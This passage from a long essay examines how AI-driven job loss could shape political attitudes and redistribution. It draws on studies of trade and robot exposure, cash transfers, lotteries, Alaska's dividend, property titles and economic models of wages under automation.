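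Jones, Owen and Sung (2024) come closer to measuring how one group sees another. They compared the import exposure of white and Black workers in the same area between 2000 and 2020. Where imports hit white workers harder than Black workers, people expressed more hostility toward Black Americans and the Republican presidential vote rose, even with the area's total exposure held constant. Black workers had not caused the losses, but white residents may have resented losing ground relative to them, which would fit the idea that rank is zero-sum. However, hostility toward a group is not the same as a belief about where its gains come from.

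### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Robots are a closer parallel to AI, because the firms that install them usually produce more. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They didn't judge people's risk by their current jobs, because a former welder who now drives a delivery van would look safe from factory robots even if robots had displaced him.

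Instead the researchers estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the labour market that existed before robots spread. Their measure is, in essence,

exposure = sum over occupations of (chance of holding the job × how easily machines can do it) × pace of robot adoption in the country

Someone equally likely to hold either of two jobs, one rated 0.8 for ease of automation and the other 0.2, would score 0.5 before the last step. In an earlier version of the study, Anelli and the same co-authors checked whether robots were driving the result by using the pace of robot adoption in other countries to predict adoption at home.

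People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to the three researchers' university, Bocconi. That is a large difference, because average support for these parties was only about 5 percent. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for opposition to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status. Anelli and colleagues found that exposure also increased support for the radical left, but by significantly less.

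More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract, and were less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The earlier version also reports that they felt less able to influence politics. Someone can be dissatisfied with democracy for ignoring them and still respect their opponents' rights, as many Chartists did, so these answers don't establish that more exposed people became more anti-pluralist.

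It is still unclear why the reaction favoured the right. Stanig suspects, in PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that the decline of labour unions is part of the answer. Recent American strikes fit this idea. Dorrell reports that dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries in 2024 and won protection against fully automated equipment, and that Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023 after nearly five months on strike. Both groups had a union and made demands about the technology itself. Workers without a union may have no obvious way to bargain over machines, and the politicians who promise to help them may talk mostly about immigrants.

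### Misdirected blame

In a review of research on technology and politics, Gallego and Kurer (2022) suggest that voters may misunderstand what is changing the economy and blame the wrong things. Nicole Wu found evidence of this in a 2016 national survey of Americans (*Misattributed Blame?*, 2022). Workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want tighter limits on immigration, even after Wu controlled for the usual explanations of these views. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz reported a similar link in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020). In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht expects that politicians will be able to direct worries about AI at scapegoats too.

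Immigrants and foreign workers may be easier to blame than machines because people already think of them as rivals and governments have familiar ways to keep them out. But a machinist who knows a robot replaced him may still oppose immigration because he wants fewer competitors for the jobs that remain. Researchers can't distinguish him from someone who believes immigrants took the job if their surveys cover only policy preferences.

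Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020). They argued that differences of race and religion look small next to robots, so people may start to see all humans as one group. In six studies with 3,312 participants, people who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about other human groups. In experiments, drawing participants' attention to robot workers reduced their prejudice, made them more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives, and led them to divide wages more equally between groups in a simulated economy. A stronger sense of common humanity helped explain the effect.

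These experiments changed what people were thinking about, but nobody lost a job. The studies of trade and robots followed people through real economic changes, but they show less clearly what voters were thinking. Both sets of findings could be right, because people might feel more united when they imagine a robot workforce but more divided when they compete for the last openings at a local warehouse.

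An experiment could test this by separately varying whether participants think about robots and whether they believe their own jobs are at risk. A stronger test would be to survey the same workers before and after AI replaced some of them, using the four questions in the zero-sum index. Their answers should differ depending on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Zero-sum answers about income classes | Zero-sum answers about immigrants and ethnic groups |
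|---|---|---|
| Workers react only to their own loss | Little change | Little change |
| Workers blame the wrong people | Little change | Rise |
| Workers see all humans as one group | Unclear | Fall |
| Workers become more zero-sum in general | Rise | Rise |

The first row is the easiest to overlook. A displaced worker can vote for a radical party, support a ban on automation and be furious with an employer without changing any general belief about how people get rich. None of the voting studies measured that belief, so they could not detect the difference. However, if many workers concluded from their own case that owners had gained at their expense, zero-sum answers about income classes could become more common while those about immigrants stayed the same.

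### Hall's argument about jobless prosperity

In May 2026, Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who has studied the politics of Chinese import competition, applied this history to AI in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. He imagines fast growth combined with large job losses. In the Depression, he points out, the financial elite suffered along with farmers and the unemployed, which helped make the New Deal possible. In the AI boom he imagines, the elite would be getting richer. Voters would be "furious about being shut out of a booming" economy and might stop the boom altogether.

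Hall uses "backlash" to mean concrete demands for punitive policies, which go well beyond a poor opinion of AI. He expects these demands if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. He stresses that nobody knows whether AI will destroy jobs on a large scale.

The two-point figure comes from studies of presidential elections, which suggest that each extra percentage point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point. A two-point loss would have turned Donald Trump's 2024 victory into a defeat. Hall calls the threshold "obviously arbitrary" and admits that he is speculating. The studies cover periods in which unemployment usually rose as growth fell, so their findings may not apply to a boom. They also measure votes against the party in power. Voters often replace a government over the economy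 without demanding anything radical from the next one, so a two-point loss wouldn't necessarily produce the backlash Hall describes.

The second condition, that people blame AI, may matter more. If they blamed immigrants or trade instead, the same job losses could lead to tariffs and closed borders while AI companies carried on much as before. Hall also expects the reaction to spread well beyond the unemployed, because voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves. A nurse with a secure job might change her vote because her son can't find a first office job. Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated*, cites surveys in which highly educated people are now almost as worried as others about losing their jobs to technology. If so, the politics of AI may differ from the politics of robots, which mostly threatened factory workers.

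AI companies have proposed policies to address the problem early. OpenAI has proposed a 32-hour week without a pay cut, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots, and Anthropic has suggested sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power and help for displaced workers. Hall doubts that such plans can settle the matter, for reasons of history, legitimacy and escalation.

Hall argues that people have historically won social contracts by fighting for them. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while strikers and populists such as Huey Long were threatening something more radical. Hall also questions the legitimacy of terms written by the companies responsible for the disruption, because they would be protecting their own position before the people affected have organised or decided what they want. He compares this to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun. He expects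 demands to go beyond anything the companies have offered, to bans on AI in some industries, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and far higher taxes.

British history partly supports him, since Parliament gave the Chartists almost nothing at first, and most of their demands became law only after decades of pressure. Germany is a harder case because Otto von Bismarck introduced health, accident and old-age insurance from above in the 1880s, partly to draw workers away from the socialists, and the system outlasted his government. But Bismarck was responding to a movement that already existed, and he could use the power of the state to enforce the bargain. An AI company has no comparable movement to bargain with and no way to bind itself for decades.

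Hall would rather have the companies publish data on how AI is changing work, and commit in advance to share profits and compensate workers if unemployment passes an agreed level. He wants researchers to prepare better policies before a crisis, because governments in a hurry tend to use whatever ideas are available. A binding promise of compensation might also have helped the farm labourers of 1830, whose unrest was weaker where they had another way to earn a living.

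## What happens to attitudes when income no longer comes from work

Displaced workers could be compensated in several ways. A legislature could vote for a payment each year, a law could set a dividend by a rule, or people could own capital and live on the returns. All three would provide income that doesn't depend on work, but some payments are easier to cut than others, and recipients may feel more entitled to some than to others. The closest evidence comes from cash experiments, lotteries, Alaska's oil dividend and people who unexpectedly came to own land or shares. All the recipients lived in societies where people still mostly supported themselves by working.

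### Transfers, dividends and ownership

Suppose ten people live in an automated economy, and one of them owns all the machines, which earn 100 a year. The government decides to divide 40 of this equally among all ten. The table shows what happens if the machines' earnings later double.

| Arrangement | Each person's payment at first | After earnings double | What a government must do to cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
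| A transfer that the legislature votes on each year and doesn't raise | 4 | 4 | Pass a smaller budget |
| A dividend fixed at 40 percent of the machines' earnings | 4 | 8 | Change or override the rule |
| Equal personal shares in 40 percent of the machines | 4 | 8 | Tax or seize private property |

With the fixed transfer, the owner's income rises from 64 to 164 while the other nine people gain nothing, so they would be right to say that all the growth went to the owner.

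Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main proposals for an economy in which AI can do every valuable task better than people. In their model, production needs physical capital and cognitive work:

output = F(physical capital, G(human work, AI))

Production requires both machines and instructions for them. Once AI can supply all the instructions, human work is no longer essential. AI software can be copied onto any suitable hardware, so hardware such as chips and robots becomes the scarce input. In the long run, hardware owners receive almost all income, and the shares going to workers and to AI software both shrink toward zero.

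If this is right, a "token tax" on the use of AI models would reduce inequality only for a while, because the income it taxes would become a tiny part of the economy. That conclusion is less certain if a few companies can keep charging high prices for their models, a possibility the researchers largely leave out of their framework. They expect lasting results from a universal basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and grows with capital income, and from universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the returns on capital.

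The two can produce the same incomes, as the last two rows of the table show. If the government taxes capital income at a rate t and pays out the proceeds equally, then in a fully automated economy

variance of incomes = (1 − t)² × variance of capital incomes

A 40 percent tax would therefore leave 36 percent of the original variance. But the same few people would still own the machines, and Growiec and colleagues expect them to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. Universal basic capital would spread ownership itself, though the researchers argue that it would stay spread out only if people could not sell their shares or accumulate other people's.

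Another proposal, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, would require companies to buy tradable permits before building robots or computing hardware. The state would pay the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend." The effect would resemble a capital tax but would be harder to avoid, because companies would pay before they built anything.

### American proposals for a public stake in AI

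By the summer of 2026, several American politicians wanted the public to own part of the AI industry. Gardels's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* describes a bill Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting to impose a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies, payable in stock. A government fund would hold the shares, use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions, and pay Americans directly. Sam Altman met Sanders and agreed with the general idea, but thought 50 percent was too much. Altman has proposed a 2.5 percent tax on companies above a certain market value, also payable in shares.

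Speaking about public stakes, Donald Trump said "it almost becomes a partnership with the American public." Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, supports a public wealth fund but doesn't want the government to own AI companies directly. He would put index or mutual funds into individual accounts. Governor Gavin Newsom of California also wants families, not the government, to hold the shares. Senator Elizabeth Warren would instead raise taxes on corporations and capital gains to pay for health care, education and unemployment insurance. Later legislatures could then decide how much to spend.

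Gardels, who has long campaigned for universal basic capital, sees the two parties converging. They seem to agree that the public should have a stake, but not on who would control the shares, and some Republicans want company contributions to be voluntary. Sanders's fund would also give Congress a large sum to argue over every year unless the law fixed the payments. Personal accounts would avoid much of that argument, though small ones would hardly replace a salary. California's existing programme puts up to $1,500 into an account for each low-income first grader, to spend once they reach college age.

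### What money alone does to political views

The largest American test of regular cash payments found almost no change in people's politics. Non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month for comparison. The researchers assigned people at random, so later differences between the groups should be due to the money. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, the payments had no significant effect on voting, party loyalty, opinions on policy, trust in institutions or support for democracy.

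The recipients did become slightly warmer toward other people, rating both their own racial group and other racial groups about 2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. They also thought better of their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. OpenResearch suggests that the money put people in a better mood, and that this affected how they judged everything else. Someone in a good mood may like other groups more without changing their mind about whether those groups' gains come at others' expense.

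Recipients didn't lose respect for work, either. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, the academic paper on these results, reports some evidence that they came to see work as more important for individuals and society, and even as a condition for receiving government help. This is surprising, since they were getting $1,000 a month with no conditions. One explanation is that the payments made it easier to look for a good job or train for one, but that wouldn't apply if AI had taken the jobs.

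The source of the money may also matter. OpenResearch thinks government payments have changed political views in other studies because people credited the government for them. If so, a public AI dividend could affect politics more than these gifts did, and so could a cut to it, since people would know whom to blame. The experiment also paid only a few people, so recipients could compare themselves favourably with neighbours who received nothing. They couldn't do that if everybody received the same amount.

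Lotteries let researchers examine the effects of much larger sums. Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), in *Pocketbook Politics*, studied 3,362 people from two Swedish lotteries who answered a survey in 2016, between 5 and 22 years after the draws. The prizes totaled $277 million. The researchers compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. The survey invitation didn't mention lotteries, so respondents had little reason to adjust their answers.

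The table gives the estimated effect of each $100,000 won, in standard deviations.

| Attitude | Effect of $100,000 |
|---|---|
| Opposition to taxes on capital | 0.044 |
| Opposition to redistribution | −0.001 (not significant) |
| Placing oneself on the political right | 0.022 (not significant) |
| Belief that hard work, not luck, brings success | −0.028 (not significant) |

Only the first result is statistically significant, and it comes mainly from views on taxes on wealth, inheritance and property. Self-interest is the obvious explanation, because the winner of a $100,000 prize would have paid up to $803 a year under Sweden's old wealth tax. The effect is small. If it grows in proportion to the prize, it would take about $1.1 million to shift someone's views by half a standard deviation. Brännlund and colleagues found no effect on views about immigration or globalisation.

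The results of other lottery studies are partly similar. Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald found that British winners moved to the right, and further the more they had won. American winners of large prizes became more hostile to estate taxes, but their broader political views didn't change.

These results don't support the idea that more money makes people less zero-sum. Zero-sum thinkers tend to favour redistribution and tighter immigration rules, and the Swedish winners didn't change their views on either. The surveys didn't measure zero-sum beliefs, which a lottery prize might change without changing policy views. The results do suggest that people who come to live on capital will resist taxes on it. If only some people owned AI shares, they might well oppose giving shares to everybody else.

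### Alaska's dividend and the fight over its size

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982. A constitutional amendment requires the state to put a quarter of certain revenues, mostly from oil, into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the money. For more than three decades, a formula based on the fund's earnings set the dividend. Every eligible resident received the same amount, and the legislature didn't have to vote on it.

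In 2016, when the state had a budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half the money for the dividend. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). It held that the constitution didn't set the fund's income aside for dividends, so the payment "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs," as iNFOnews reported. The dividend had been set by a formula, but now politicians vote on it each year. According to Fortune (2025), lawmakers have since abandoned the formula because most consider it unaffordable, and the dividend is often one of the last things they settle in budget negotiations.

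The 2026 budget shows how wide the range of outcomes has become. An early draft included no dividend, as a placeholder. The Juneau Independent reported that a committee then voted 6 to 5 for the full amount under the old formula, more than $3,650 per person. KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports that the House cut this to about $1,500 because paying the full amount would have meant taking nearly $1.5 billion from the state's main savings account. The same budget gave public schools another $148 million. In the end, nearly 600,000 Alaskans were due to receive $1,000 each, plus $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

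The extra money for schools would have added about $250 to each dividend. With revenue and savings fixed, more money for one means less for the other, so Alaskans who see a zero-sum conflict between dividends and schools are right. But every eligible resident gets the same payment, so the conflict isn't between one group of recipients and another. Parents of schoolchildren might give up some of their dividend for better schools, while a retired couple might prefer the cash.

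Persily (2026), in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*, complains that candidates promise bigger dividends every election year. Walker, who was running for governor again in 2026, instead proposed with his running mate to pay everyone $10,000 once and then end the dividend, as Stone (2026) reports in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*. The payment equals ten years of dividends at the 2026 rate but less than three years under the old formula, so whether it is a good offer depends on which dividend people think they are entitled to.

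The long dispute tells us little about Alaskans' zero-sum beliefs, but it shows that a rule in ordinary law gives a dividend limited protection once money is short. An AI dividend might be safer while AI income was growing quickly, because governments could pay for both schools and larger dividends. It would also matter far more to its recipients, because Alaskans can treat $1,000 as extra money, while people with no wages would depend on each year's vote for their rent.

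### Owning land or shares

The best evidence on ownership comes from a natural experiment in Argentina. In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied wasteland on the edge of Buenos Aires. They believed the state owned it, but it belonged to 13 private owners. The provincial government later passed a law to buy the land and give it to the squatters. Eight owners accepted the compensation in 1986, but five went to court. As a result, some families received legal titles, while similar families nearby were still waiting two decades after they arrived.

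Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Property Rights and Beliefs*, used a 2003 survey to compare the two groups. They focused on 313 households that had arrived before the owners made their decisions and so couldn't have chosen their plots with titles in mind. Some families missed out on a title because they moved away or didn't complete the paperwork. To keep this from distorting the comparison, the researchers based their estimates on which plots the state had offered to the squatters.

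| Belief | Without title | With title |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible to succeed on your own | 32% | 44% |
| Money is important for happiness | 49% | 67% |
| You can trust other people | 30% | 41% |
| People who make an effort end up better off | 74% | 79% (not significant) |

Squatters with titles scored 2.30 on an index that counted how many of the four answers each person gave, compared with 2.34 for the general population of Buenos Aires and 1.84 for squatters without titles. The differences hardly changed when the researchers took income, education and house size into account, so higher living standards don't seem to explain them. Something about legal ownership itself may have mattered. *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007), the published version of the study, also reports that squatters with titles held beliefs more favourable to free markets.

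None of the four questions measures zero-sum thinking. The one about trust comes closest, but surveys give conflicting results on whether zero-sum thinkers trust other people less. The comparison group may also have become less trusting, because those families watched their neighbours get titles while their own cases were held up in court for years. If so, part of the gap between the groups comes from that disappointment, and giving titles to everybody would have had a smaller effect.

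Political argument may also undo beliefs of this kind. *Reality versus propaganda in the formation of beliefs about privatization* found that people who gained access to water through a privatised company rated water privatisation 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale. Showing people government propaganda against privatisation almost cancelled out this gain. People with AI shares might likewise think better of the AI industry until a popular politician told them they were being cheated.

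In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) tested whether a much smaller stake could change how people saw a conflict. Before Israel's 2015 election, they randomly gave some of 1,345 Jewish voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth about $50 or $100. These participants could trade part of their holdings every week for up to seven weeks. They answered questions about politics in separate surveys, which they didn't connect with the investment study.

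Support for parties that wanted to restart peace talks was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than the comparison group's 25 percent. Support for parties sceptical of talks was 4 to 5 points lower than the comparison group's 36 percent. Participants who had already left the market by election day changed at least as much as those who still had money in it, so they weren't simply voting to raise the value of their shares. Participants also became more optimistic about what a peace agreement would do for Israel's economy. The researchers still found an effect on voting intentions a year later.

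This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that shared ownership will weaken zero-sum thinking. Participants seem to have become more aware that both sides could gain from peace. But the shift didn't extend to economic policy, where their views moved slightly to the right, if at all.

A similar experiment in England did change economic views. Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo recruited 2,700 adults, most of whom had never invested in the stock market, and gave 1,560 of them £50 to invest over six weeks. VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views* reports that the investors moved to the right on inequality, redistribution and the role of luck in success. The shift equaled 9 to 12 percent of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters, and most of it lasted a year. It was larger for people who traded company shares with real money. The researchers found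 no clear effect from pretend money or from bets on American baseball teams.

Whether people's own investments did well made little difference to their views. Margalit and Shayo suggest that investors became more familiar with markets and more confident that ordinary people could succeed in them. If so, the experience of choosing and following investments changed their views more than the money did. That is a problem for universal basic capital, because a ban on selling shares or acquiring more would keep ownership equal but would also take away most of that experience. A citizen who received quarterly payments from shares she couldn't sell might hardly notice that she owned them.

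### Effort, luck and income that nobody works for

People are more willing to accept that someone else has more if they think that person earned it. Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden tested this in an experiment published in 2020. Americans and Norwegians decided how to divide money between two strangers who had done some online work. One of the strangers started with all of it, either because they had worked more productively or because they had won a lottery. Participants in both countries divided the money much more equally when a lottery had decided who started with it. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in both cases.

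Real economies rarely separate effort from luck as clearly as the experiment did. The founder of an AI company may have worked hard for shares that a nephew then inherits without working. If AI did nearly all the work, more high incomes would resemble the nephew's and would be harder to defend as a reward for effort. The experiment suggests that people would then want more redistribution, even if they didn't think those receiving the incomes had taken anything from anyone.

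Luck alone doesn't always make people want higher taxes. Washington Monthly describes a survey in which Americans thought lottery winners should pay about 15 percent of a jackpot in tax, whether they had won $1 million or $100 million. Republicans and Democrats differed by 3 points. In an earlier study, people suggested an average rate of 37 percent for those with incomes of $750,000 or $1 million. The surveys may differ in other ways, but the gap is large and is in the opposite direction from what the experiment would suggest.

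One explanation is that anyone can buy a lottery ticket. People may mind luck less when everyone had the same chance, and more when the winners had an advantage from birth. Becker's *Mind the Income Gaps?* found that Americans underestimate the income gaps associated with sex, race and family background. When people saw the correct figures, they adjusted their views on redistribution, and the effects lasted more than a year.

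How people judge AI fortunes may therefore depend on who had a chance to share in them. An office worker whose pension fund bought AI shares early might see the owners as fellow investors who did especially well. Someone who had no savings when AI arrived, and could no longer save from wages, would have better grounds for saying that people like him never had a chance to compete. Giving everybody equal shares would partly answer that complaint, but it would not explain why some people still owned a thousand times more.

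### From who deserves the money to who belongs

A universal payment avoids some familiar arguments. Officials don't have to decide whether an applicant is too ill to work or has looked hard enough for a job, and taxpayers have less reason to suspect particular recipients of cheating. In Alaska, politicians argue about the size of the dividend, not about which poor families have earned it. But the cash experiment suggests that people don't easily give up the idea that help should depend on work. In an economy with few jobs, voters who still felt this way might want to make payments depend on studying, volunteering or caring for relatives instead.

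The state also has to decide who counts as a member. Alaska's original plan would have paid residents $50 for every year they had lived there since statehood in 1959, so a long-time resident would have received far more than a recent arrival. The US Supreme Court struck this down in 1982, so newcomers who meet the residence rules now get the same dividend as everyone else.

Equal payments make the number of recipients important. If a fixed sum R goes to N people, then

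payment per person = R / N

A payment of $1,000 to each of Alaska's 600,000 recipients totals $600 million. If another 30,000 people moved to the state and the total stayed the same, each payment would fall to $952. In today's economy the total can grow, because newcomers work and pay taxes. In an economy where machines did almost everything, an immigrant might add very little to the total while still receiving a full share. A citizen who said that each new arrival cost her money would then be correctly describing a zero-sum situation. As a result, many more people might give zero-sum answers to Chinoy and colleagues' question about whether non-citizens' gains come at citizens' expense.

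Personal ownership would change the form of this conflict. Immigrants wouldn't reduce the value of shares citizens already held, so citizens would lose nothing by admitting them. But the immigrants would arrive with no income from capital and little chance of earning wages. A government could issue them new shares, diluting everyone else's, or leave them as a permanent class who owned nothing.

The problem is larger between countries. Sanders's fund would pay Americans, but AI companies also earn money abroad and may displace workers there. Growiec and colleagues point out that a country behind the technological frontier could lose much of its AI income to foreign owners, and that capital can move to wherever taxes are lower. They discuss a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in each country, so that companies couldn't avoid paying by moving their headquarters.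 If Kenya adopted such a rule, a Kenyan call-centre worker who lost his job to an American AI system would have some claim on the income the system generated in Kenya.

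## When a larger economy lowers the stakes of distribution and when it raises them

A citizen who objects to sharing an AI dividend with new arrivals may be right that her interests conflict with theirs. Other zero-sum beliefs about AI could also be accurate, depending on who gains and who loses. A much larger economy might make such conflicts less bitter, because a loss matters less to people who have plenty. But it might also give people more to fight over, and some things they want, such as status and power, don't become more plentiful as output grows.

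### Growth that makes some workers poorer

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy with three kinds of workers. Translators, customer service agents and routine coders can be replaced by AI. Engineers and researchers build AI, and other employers want them too. Doctors, teachers and managers can't easily be replaced by AI, but they become more productive by using it. As AI improves, pay for doctors, teachers and managers rises in line with total output, and pay for those who build AI rises faster. Pay for the replaceable workers falls, even though the economy is growing.

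Their pay falls because a company can either hire a translator or buy the same work from an AI system, so the translator can't charge more than the AI costs. When AI becomes more productive, its price drops and her wage drops with it. The builders gain because AI companies and other employers compete to hire them. While AI is spreading, the gap between the two groups follows a simple rule:

builders' wage / replaceable workers' wage = (k × AI productivity)^(1/b)

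Here b is the builders' share of the cost of producing AI, and k is a constant that depends on b. The table shows a simple case with only these two groups, equal in size. Builders produce AI without help from the others, so b and k are both 1. Companies start using AI when its productivity reaches 1, and total output at that point is 100.

| AI productivity | Total output | Replaceable workers' income | Builders' income | Tax on builders that keeps the others at 50 | Tax on builders that makes incomes equal |
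|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 125 | 25 | 100 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 167 | 17 | 150 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 213 | 13 | 200 | 19% | 47% |

When AI productivity reaches 4, the builders have gained 50 and the replaceable workers have lost 25. A translator who says that the builders gained at her expense would be right about half of their gain, since the other half is new output. In a version of the model where replaceable workers also help to produce AI, for example by testing it, their pay eventually stops falling and grows with the economy again, but they never regain their old share.

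Because total output rises, a government can tax the builders and leave everyone better off than before. If it only wants to protect the replaceable workers' old income, the tax rate needed rises and then falls, because the builders' pay eventually grows faster than the shortfall. If it wants everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. Two parties that both want to compensate these workers could therefore disagree more and more about taxes as AI improves.

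Retraining wouldn't narrow the gap, because the wage ratio depends on AI's productivity and not on how many workers are in each group. A translator who became an engineer would earn more, but the remaining translators would still earn just as little relative to engineers.

Taxing AI companies' profits might not raise enough at first, either. Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that controls AI and restricts its supply to keep the price high. In their simulation, its profits cover the replaceable workers' losses only once AI productivity reaches about 5.9 times the level at which companies began to use it. Until then, the government would also have to tax the builders, or the owners of scarce inputs such as chips, energy and land. A public stake in AI companies could avoid part of this problem, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect in later years.

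The model makes compensation look easier than it would be, because people in it work just as much however heavily the government taxes them. Taxes on capital may be more costly. Dorrell reports that economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used data on UK households to simulate a 15 percent tax on capital income. Many households gained, but households as a whole lost more than £2 of income for every £1 of tax the government collected. If that estimate is right, redistributing money this way would be negative-sum in money terms, even if it helped people who needed the money more.

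### Wages when AI can do every task

Jackson and Kanik assume that there will always be some human work that AI can't do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens if AI can eventually do all human work. They divide work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the tasks that need the least computing power first, then those that need more.

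Automation raises wages at first. Workers move to the tasks that machines can't do yet, and these become more valuable as machines produce more of everything else. Eventually so many workers crowd into the remaining tasks that wages fall. Investment in more machines pushes wages back up by making the remaining human tasks scarce again. But once machines can do every task, employers will pay a worker no more than it costs to use a machine instead.

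In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. From then on, output grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay flat. At that rate, output would be 27 times larger after two more decades, but workers with no other income would have gained nothing. In another simulation, AI automates many jobs quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages also collapse in that case, but begin to recover around the ninth year.

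A government could keep wages growing by slowing automation, but Korinek and Suh calculate that the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of what it could have. The interests of workers who live only on wages would therefore conflict with those of everyone who gains from higher output, unless the government found another way to share that output with them.

Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even when automation proceeds at its historical pace. If AI also automates research, technology can improve fast enough to lift wages again. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely but do not combine them, so their results don't show which would be stronger.

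Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes more hopefully that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and kept producing exactly as before, they would earn as much as they used to. A competitive market already puts people where they add most to output, so their pay in the AI economy must be at least that high. Particular skills can still lose value, and the labour share falls towards zero as computing power grows.

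The two models seem to disagree because they differ in what workers own. In Restrepo's model, production before AI needs only labour, so workers could recreate that economy by themselves. In Korinek and Suh's, about a third of income already goes to the owners of capital, and workers who left to produce on their own without machines would produce less than before. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if production depends on other scarce resources, because the zone without AI would have to compete for them. The combined income from wages, land and other such resources would still rise, but that wouldn't help a worker who owned no land.

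Shares of income are always zero-sum, because they add up to 100 percent. If the labour share falls by 20 percentage points, the share going to others must rise by the same amount, even if every worker is richer than before. Someone who hears only that "capital is taking a growing share" can't tell whether workers have lost money or have gained less than the owners of capital.

### How much a loss hurts when people are richer

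If AI made everyone ten times richer, people might care less about who gets what, because losing a tenth of a large income wouldn't threaten their food or housing. This argument depends on how quickly additional income becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

Economists describe that value with a utility function, u(c), which gives the benefit a person gets from an income of c. The cost of losing 10 percent is

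loss = u(c) − u(0.9c)

The table gives an illustration with three common functions.

| Utility function | Loss at an income of 1 | Loss at an income of 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln c (logarithmic) | 0.105 | 0.105 | None |
| −1/c | 0.111 | 0.011 | A tenth as large |
| 2√c | 0.103 | 0.325 | About three times as large |

Under all three functions, additional income becomes less valuable as people get richer, so losing $1,000 always hurts a rich person less than a poor one. But political disputes are often about percentages, such as tax rates, and the amounts at stake grow with the economy. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel out, and people have as much reason to fight a 10 percent tax as they did when they were poorer. With −1/c they have much less reason, and with 2√c they have more. Growth therefore reduces conflict over percentages only if the value of additional income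 falls faster than it does under logarithmic utility.

Korinek and Suh use a utility function equivalent to −1/c in their simulations, but as an assumption about how people save. In a 2008 study, Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell used happiness surveys from more than 50 countries to estimate how quickly the value of extra income declines as people get richer. They found that it declines somewhat faster than logarithmic utility implies. By their central estimate, a 10 percent loss of income would hurt a little over half as much after incomes had risen tenfold. This gives the abundance argument only moderate support, and the calculation extends the estimate to incomes that few people in the surveys had.

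The argument also holds only if the percentage at stake stays the same. Someone who lives on wages today might lose 10 percent of her income to a new tax. If AI made her ten times richer but nine-tenths of her income came from a government payment, a hostile legislature could take 90 percent. Even with −1/c, the utility function most favourable to abundance, this loss would lower her utility by 0.9, about eight times as much as a 10 percent loss at her original income.

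Growth doesn't lower the stakes of distribution for people who don't share in it. If utility is −1/c, where c is consumption, a translator whose income has fallen by half loses twice as much utility from a 10 percent cut as she would have before, however rich everyone else has become.

### Fighting over a larger prize

Groups don't simply accept whatever division of income politics gives them. They lobby, campaign and strike to improve it, and this uses up money and time that could have produced something. The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of such contests, in which a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth V and a rival spends x, then

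expected gain = V × x / (x + others' spending) − x

Each additional dollar improves the chance of winning by less than the one before. Rivals keep spending until another dollar would bring back less than a dollar on average. If there are n equal rivals, each ends up spending

x = (n − 1) × V / n²

The same result follows from the formula for contestants' profits in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021). Two rivals each spend a quarter of the prize's value, or half in total, while ten rivals together spend 90 percent.

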